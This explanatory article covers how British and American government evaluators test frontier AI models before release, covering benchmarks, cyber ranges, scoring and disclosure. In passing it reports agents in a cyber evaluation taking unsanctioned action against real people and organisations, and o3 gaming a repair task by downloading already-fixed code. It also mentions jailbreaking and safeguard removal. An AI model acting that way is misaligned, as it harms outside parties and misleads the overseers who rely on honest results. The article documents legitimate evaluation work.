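# How governments use capability benchmarks to assess frontier AI models before release

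## What is a capability benchmark, and which governments test models before release?

The UK and US governments test some of the most capable AI models before public release, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. The two main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the US Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The argument for government testing is that officials should not have to take a company's word about its own product. As the UK's minister for AI, Narayan told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

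A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. This group changes quickly, and a frontier model of 2024 was far behind the leaders by 2026. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it to the public or to outside customers.

### A task and its scoring rule

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to measure what a model can do and compare it with other models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark as "essentially a standardized test for AI".

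The capture-the-flag task, a common exercise in computer security, is a good example because its scoring rule is simple. The evaluators build a small computer system with a security weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. They give the model some tools and tell it to find the flag. The model succeeds only if it returns the right string, which proves that it broke in, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

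A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. On the harder tasks, AISI averaged five runs per model and limited each run to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A model that found the flag in three of five runs would score 60% on that task. AISI reported the average success rate for each level of difficulty. Mythos Preview reached 73% on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

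Other benchmarks look more like a school exam. AISI describes a common technique in which evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model and a program scores the answers. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI and announced in October 2026, has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

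Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be ones no model had seen, because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests. If a model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. This is one reason for a government to want its own tests and to keep them private.

Capability evaluation is the wider work of finding out what a model can do. It may include benchmarks, experts probing the model by hand, and trials in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Such trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources. AISI's cyber evaluations began in 2023 with evaluators questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to simulated attacks of many steps, as models became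 too capable for the earlier tests.

### Ability, safeguards and harm

Three different questions are easily confused: what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how likely real-world harm is. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the evaluator learns that the refusal training worked, but not how much chemistry the model knows. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. A score from such a version describes what the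 model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, and the product that customers use may behave very differently.

Evaluators test safeguards separately, by leaving the protections on and trying to get past them with prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports both capability and safeguard results for an open-weight model, which its Chinese developer lets anyone download and run. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capabilities and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capabilities. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed. In a summary of the assessment, NIST (2026) added that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, but that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its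 safeguards however robust they are. The capability result therefore deserves most of the attention when a model is open-weight.

A model can also recognise that a request is risky and still comply. Scale found that models still answered most of the DualChem questions they identified as having both good and bad uses. Its researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

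Neither kind of result gives the probability of harm. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it network access. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The chance of real damage also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get access to the model, what they could do without it, and how quickly their targets fix known weaknesses. A capability benchmark measures none of these. An official who calls a model dangerous because of its score is also making a judgement about these factors, which may well be right but needs its own evidence.

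### The testing bodies and their powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it cannot demand access to a model or block a release. It gets access through agreements with developers. In its review of 2025, AISI listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere as parties to memoranda with the UK government that include commitments to work with the institute. It also listed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It says it supports developers' "safety-related decisions", but companies may ignore its advice. Whether advice is enough has become a political question in Britain, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's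 AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

The American centre has a similar job but a much weaker position. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out, so an administration can reshape it without asking Congress.

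The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a small budget. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what AISI gets. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal, put it at $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

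The centre cannot block a release either, though the administration has gone further by other means. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The centre's independence therefore matters more than its formal powers would suggest, and it is in some doubt. In the spring of 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the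 White House. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press, the arrangement had become one of informal reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings, while defenders expect the arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, is a newer participant. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave it the lead on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and provides no new money. The cost of the benchmark is not public. Developers submit models for review voluntarily, and the order does not require them to obtain a license, so the NSA cannot use the review to forbid a release.

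Unlike all of these bodies, the European AI Office has legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 and funds it from its own budget, and it oversees general-purpose models under the European AI Act. The Commission can require a developer to provide information and access for an evaluation, ask it to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. However, developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model in Europe.

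### How access grew

Apart from the European office, these bodies have obtained their access one agreement at a time.

- November 2023: the British and American governments announced their institutes, both with the name AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: the UK institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly.
- August 2024: the US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They promised access to major new models both before and after release. The Congressional Research Service observes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.
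- November and December 2024: the two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
- February 2025: the UK institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported a turn towards crime and national security.
- June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, re-established the American institute as CAISI, and presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security".
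- May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's directives. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day.
- September 2026: President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "super intelligence". By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI.

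SecureWorld concluded from the May agreements that every major American frontier developer now took part in voluntary testing before release, but the five companies it named did not include Meta. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on evaluation methods under the agreements, alongside the national security tests. A company that submits its models may therefore also help to shape the methods.

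### What the public gets to see

When it announced the May 2026 agreements, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Most of these evaluations were unpublished. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a handful from before that date that report on named models, among them a joint test with the British institute and assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

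In June 2026 Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed an account from people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Congress began asking about the silence in August. The centre did not stop publishing altogether, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. In July the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and CAISI and AISI released a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Under its new name the centre has issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until February 2027. But the models named in its 2026 assessments are Chinese. AISI published cyber results for two American models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in spring 2026. The public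 has had to rely mainly on AISI for a government evaluator's findings on American models, or on what developers choose to include in their system cards, the documents they publish with models to report their tests and safeguards.

Some secrecy is defensible, since a published set of weapons questions could help an attacker and would spoil the test for later models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is considering how much to disclose, among other subjects. It was formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* names Britain as the network's coordinator. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has ten members, including the United States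 and the European Union, and completed its first guide to good practice around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide offers recommendations to evaluators, and the network has no power over a release.

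## How does a government evaluator test a model and turn the scores into a judgement?

A pre-deployment evaluation usually has five steps. The developer gives the evaluators access to the model. The evaluators then choose their tests, set the model up with tools and a computing budget, score its attempts, and report the results. Two of the most detailed public accounts of this process are the joint British and American reports from late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. At the time, the American centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are useful mainly as illustrations.

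### Access and the choice of tests

US AISI and UK AISI had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

For the o1 test, OpenAI supplied an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, which may have lowered its scores. The institutes made no claims about other versions of the model.

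In its July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI ran capability tests on three American models with their system-level safeguards (the filters a developer runs around a model) turned off. The models still had the refusals their developers had trained into them, so their scores may be somewhat lower than they would be without any refusals.

Evaluators generally use both public and private tests. Public tests come with results from other models, and often from people, which help evaluators judge how hard the tests are. Private tests are less likely to have leaked into training text and can target a specific kind of misuse, but outsiders cannot check them.

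For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 private ones. Its experts rated each task by the skill a person would need, from "technical non-expert" up to "cybersecurity expert". The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. PhD-level experts had also answered LAB-Bench questions, which gave the evaluators a human score for comparison. CAISI has since built its own tests, including the private PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

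### Running the model

A multiple-choice test needs little more than a prompt and an answer key. Hacking and programming tasks need an agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it act. In the 2024 tests, the agent worked in a loop:

1. The evaluators' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model proposed an action, usually after some written reasoning.
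3. The software ran the action as a command in an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the record.
4. The loop started again, until the model solved the task or used up its allowance.

The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. On Cybench, o1 had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt.

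Before the full run, staff tried the set-up on a separate group of practice tasks, reviewed the results by hand, and fixed prompts and tools that were limiting the model's performance. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks, made more repairs and repeated the full run.

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024, so other evaluators don't have to build their own. Evaluators use it to define tasks, connect a model to tools, score the results and keep a detailed log of each run. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection has more than 200 pre-built evaluations, and other government institutions have adopted the software. So have Apollo Research and METR, two independent evaluators. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent for its 2026 tests of Chinese models, so the British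 and American centres share some software even when they work separately. The playbook, which AISI published in June 2026, adds guidance on isolating untrusted code, auditing calls to model providers and hosting large models.

Isolation has become a bigger concern as agents have become more capable. UK AISI disclosed in *Updates on AISI's work* that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It announced security changes to its test environments in October 2026.

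### Why one model can get very different scores

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries and computing time. A score applies only to the set-up tested, and another set-up may give a very different result.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

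Tools made a larger difference in 2024, when US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Python interpreter with standard biology packages and asked it questions about DNA and protein sequences. On the same questions, the model did slightly better than human experts when it had these tools and significantly worse than them when it did not. The tools had no clear effect on questions about cloning, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction for missing tools.

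The computing budget has become one of the most important choices in testing a model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured models' performance as the number of tokens they could use increased. It estimated each model's time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task the model completes with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. On public software engineering benchmarks, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

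More computing does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

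The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can affect a judgement of danger. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The cost of a single attempt would not deter a serious attacker, since the average run at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A full evaluation costs more because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

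Token budgets also affect comparisons between models. AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a small budget can understate the gap between a new model and an old one. It now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how performance changes between them. CAISI's published comparisons use fixed budgets, such as 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench. Output tokens count in full towards this budget and repeated input counts for very little, so an agent may process far more than 1 million tokens, and the figure is not directly comparable with AISI's budgets. A fixed budget treats all models alike, but it shows how each model performs at only one budget.

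The 2024 evaluators instead tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, knowing that this might put other models at a disadvantage. They wanted to be fairly sure of noticing if the new Claude was significantly more dangerous than existing models. This is sensible for a safety test, but it makes small differences in a ranking of models hard to interpret.

### Scoring and reporting

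For tasks where a user could easily tell whether an attempt had worked, the 2024 evaluators reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This can be much higher than the single-attempt success rate. A model with an independent 20% chance on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Pass@10 matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-attempt rate matters more if one failure would raise an alarm. On Cybench, o1 scored 45% by Pass@10 and 35% by single attempts.

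Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best older model, a difference of about one task. The evaluators measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a 36% success rate on 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is very weak evidence that the new model was better. On Cybench, the new model scored 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model, again a difference of one task, this time out of 40.

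Evaluators also read transcripts of the runs, because the success rate alone can be too low or too high. In the 2024 Claude test, some agents found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and AISI's staff counted these attempts as successes. Transcripts can also expose false successes, as when NIST found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair and could read the corrected code. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts from the o1 test and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

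Human experts may also help the model during a run. If a model failed a task on its own, AISI's staff sometimes gave it a hint or corrected one of its steps to see how much help it needed. This gives information that an automatic score cannot, because a model that needs only one hint may still be very useful to a moderately skilled attacker.

The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Four weeks after the Claude model came out, they published the technical report and a summary of the results, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AISI held back its biology findings. The institutes compared Claude mainly with models that had been on the market for months, since a new model that is no more capable than existing ones probably adds little risk. They did not give a verdict, and wrote that readers should not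 take the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

By 2026, American testing had moved closer to the national security agencies. NIST reported that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

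### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's reports on two Chinese open-weight models show how it turns many scores into one statement. Both models were already public, so these were not pre-deployment evaluations. The reports are still useful here because governments rarely publish results on unreleased models.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

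CAISI downloaded both models and ran them on its own cloud servers with their developers' recommended settings. It then repeated at least one of each developer's published tests and got matching results, which makes a serious error in its set-up less likely. The table combines the main scores from the two reports as rounded percentages. CAISI published the Opus 4.6 scores in the DeepSeek report and the GLM-5.2 scores in the later one.

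| Benchmark | What the model must do | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard capture-the-flag tasks | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 39 |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Public | 41 | – | – | 21 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
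| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
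| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

"Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

The developers had described their models more favourably. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI matched it to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Since CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, the disagreement seems to be mostly about which tests to count. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics, but was 14 to 17 points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which were in DeepSeek's technical report.

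Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the difference was only about four points.

One explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, towards well-known public tests, so their models do worse on private ones. This is plausible for PortBench, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly there too. The model may be weaker at long tasks that need tools than at answering questions. CAISI's set-up may also lower the scores. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences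 in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

### From many scores to one number

CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI uses this method because a plain average would treat easy and hard tests alike and be unfair to models that had taken different tests.

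CAISI's version has one ability number for each model, θ, and one difficulty number for each task, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1 and falls to 27% if ability is lower by 1. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. In the April evaluation, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks this way, including older benchmarks not shown in the table. It weighted the five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally.

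A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that results from other models have already fixed the difficulty of 30 tasks, and a new model solves 19 of them. An ability of θ = 1 fits its results well:

| Group of ten tasks | Difficulty δ | Chance of success if θ = 1 | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88% | 8.8 | 9 |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 7.3 | 7 |
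| Hard | 2 | 27% | 2.7 | 3 |
| Total | | | 18.8 | 19 |

The evaluator then converts the new model's ability into a time gap. Suppose the best American model had an ability of 0 a year ago, 1 six months ago and 2 today. If the new model has an ability of 1, it matches the best American model from six months ago, so it is six months behind.

Now suppose the evaluators add ten private tasks of medium difficulty. A model with θ = 1 should solve about seven, but this one solves three. It has now solved 22 of 40 tasks. The model has not changed and the evaluators have made no mistake, but the best estimate of its ability falls to about 0.44, which puts it more than nine months behind on the same timeline.

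CAISI publishes its estimates on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means it had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

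CAISI chose this statistical model because it is simple and predicts results well. Its main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe an AI model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in some subjects and far behind in others, so its overall number depends on the mix of subjects tested. Researchers at NIST have also proposed a more elaborate family of statistical models that can separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimate how hard each task is.

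### How much the choice of tests matters

On the nine benchmarks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 took, Opus 4.6 leads by an average of about 8 percentage points if each subject area has equal weight, as in CAISI's analysis. The lead falls to about 5 points if each benchmark has equal weight, mainly because mathematics then counts for more. Three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, account for the whole lead, and without them DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly ahead. This is only a rough check, because it uses plain averages and not CAISI's method.

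Those three benchmarks also count heavily towards the total. They would make up half of it if only the nine benchmarks counted, because ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score is an estimate, since CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and used its statistical model to predict the other results.

CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not selected them based on results. This is a good answer to any suspicion that it dropped tests on which the Chinese model did well. Committing in advance doesn't show that the set was the right one, though, and people could reasonably want different sets. For someone worried about cyber attacks, the capture-the-flag score matters much more than the score in competition mathematics, where all of these models are close to the maximum.

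The set of benchmarks also changed between the two reports. The 15 behind GLM-5.2's overall result left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. Part of the fall in the lag from eight months to six could come from this change, so the fall is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up. GLM-5.2 is probably still the better model, since Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked it above DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own index, by 51 to 44.

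A narrower set of tests can produce a different estimate. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI found the same on its own short cyber tasks, but in longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried specific ways of improving their performance. The two centres used different tests, so their agreement on short cyber tasks is reassuring.

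Evaluators sometimes have to base an overall estimate on a single benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on ExploitBench alone, because the way the evaluators had to host the model limited the tests they could run. They therefore gave the estimate a wider margin of error. The same report puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had reported 21%, with a standard error of about one point, earlier that month. UK AISI and CAISI did not explain the difference.

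A model can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows a lot, because the frontier doesn't advance at a steady pace. If GPT-5 was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the American frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6 and about 260 more in the two months or so between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals about a month of progress at the slower pace. The choice of tests made a far larger difference, with a lag of about two months on DeepSeek's selection and about eight on CAISI's.

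Published criticism has mostly concerned the trend in the gap between American and Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and objected that Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one. It also suggested that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI does not appear to have replied, but its report puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months and does not say in words that the lead is growing. The Decoder offered no evidence that politics had affected the choice of tests, and CAISI's advance commitment counts against the idea, though outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to see whether it is fair.

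Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months, but CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compared open models with closed ones from any country. I think eight months fairly summarises how DeepSeek V4 Pro did on CAISI's tests, but a range of four to eight months is a better guide to how far behind the leading Chinese open-weight models were in the first half of 2026.

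## What do the cyber-attack tests measure, and what have they found?

AISI's cyber tests give officials more direct evidence of what a model could do to a computer network than an estimate that it is six months behind another model. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's simulated company network without human help for the first time, and by July the best models succeeded in most of their attempts. There is much less evidence on how they would perform against a network with people defending it.

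### Capture-the-flag tasks

In 2023, when AISI was designing its first cyber tests, evaluators often graded models' written answers to questions. Good answers show that a model knows something about hacking, but not that it can break into anything. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a February 2025 talk by a member of AISI's staff, explains that the institute moved early to tasks a computer could run and score because it often had only a short time with an unreleased model and needed to learn as much as it could before writing its assessment. AISI commissioned its first capture-the-flag tasks before it began to adapt public ones.

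By 2026, UK AISI had about 95 tasks for testing cyber-attack skills such as reverse engineering, attacking websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. It uses 70 of them to compare new models with older ones, and sorts these tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
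| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The years are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says apprentice tasks require less than one year of experience. It dates models' first successes on apprentice tasks to 2023 and on expert tasks to 2025.

Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks, in April 2026, was soon no longer unusual. AISI tested GPT-5.5 at the end of that month, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts out of 105 than Mythos Preview, which isn't enough to rank them. Both models led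 GPT-5.4 by at least 16 points, which is better evidence of a real difference.

Results also depend on the computing budget. In their joint study, UK AISI and Irregular found that about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

Capture-the-flag tasks have two weaknesses as a measure of danger. Each task tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. Scoring is also all or nothing, so a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that never started. The AISI talk describes some remedies, such as checkpoints within a task and automatic graders that read the record of a run and note where the model got stuck.

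ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit on each of its 41 tasks for how far a model gets, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own choosing on the target. This last stage is the most serious because it lets an attacker take over the target. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32% overall but did not reach the last stage on any task. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. An official who saw only the overall score would not know that Kimi K3 had never reached the most serious stage.

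### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where evaluators can safely let a model attempt a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The full attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

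The evaluators give the model a goal and a starting point inside the network, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or find a way in from outside. The model has to discover the layout of the network and work out which weaknesses to use, and in what order. AISI builds in weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Since the steps form a chain, the evaluators can count how many the model completes even if it doesn't finish.

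AISI's other range in spring 2026, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as an attack in seven steps. A model has to get through ordinary office technology before it reaches the industrial part, so a model that fails the range isn't necessarily bad at attacking industrial equipment. In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office part.

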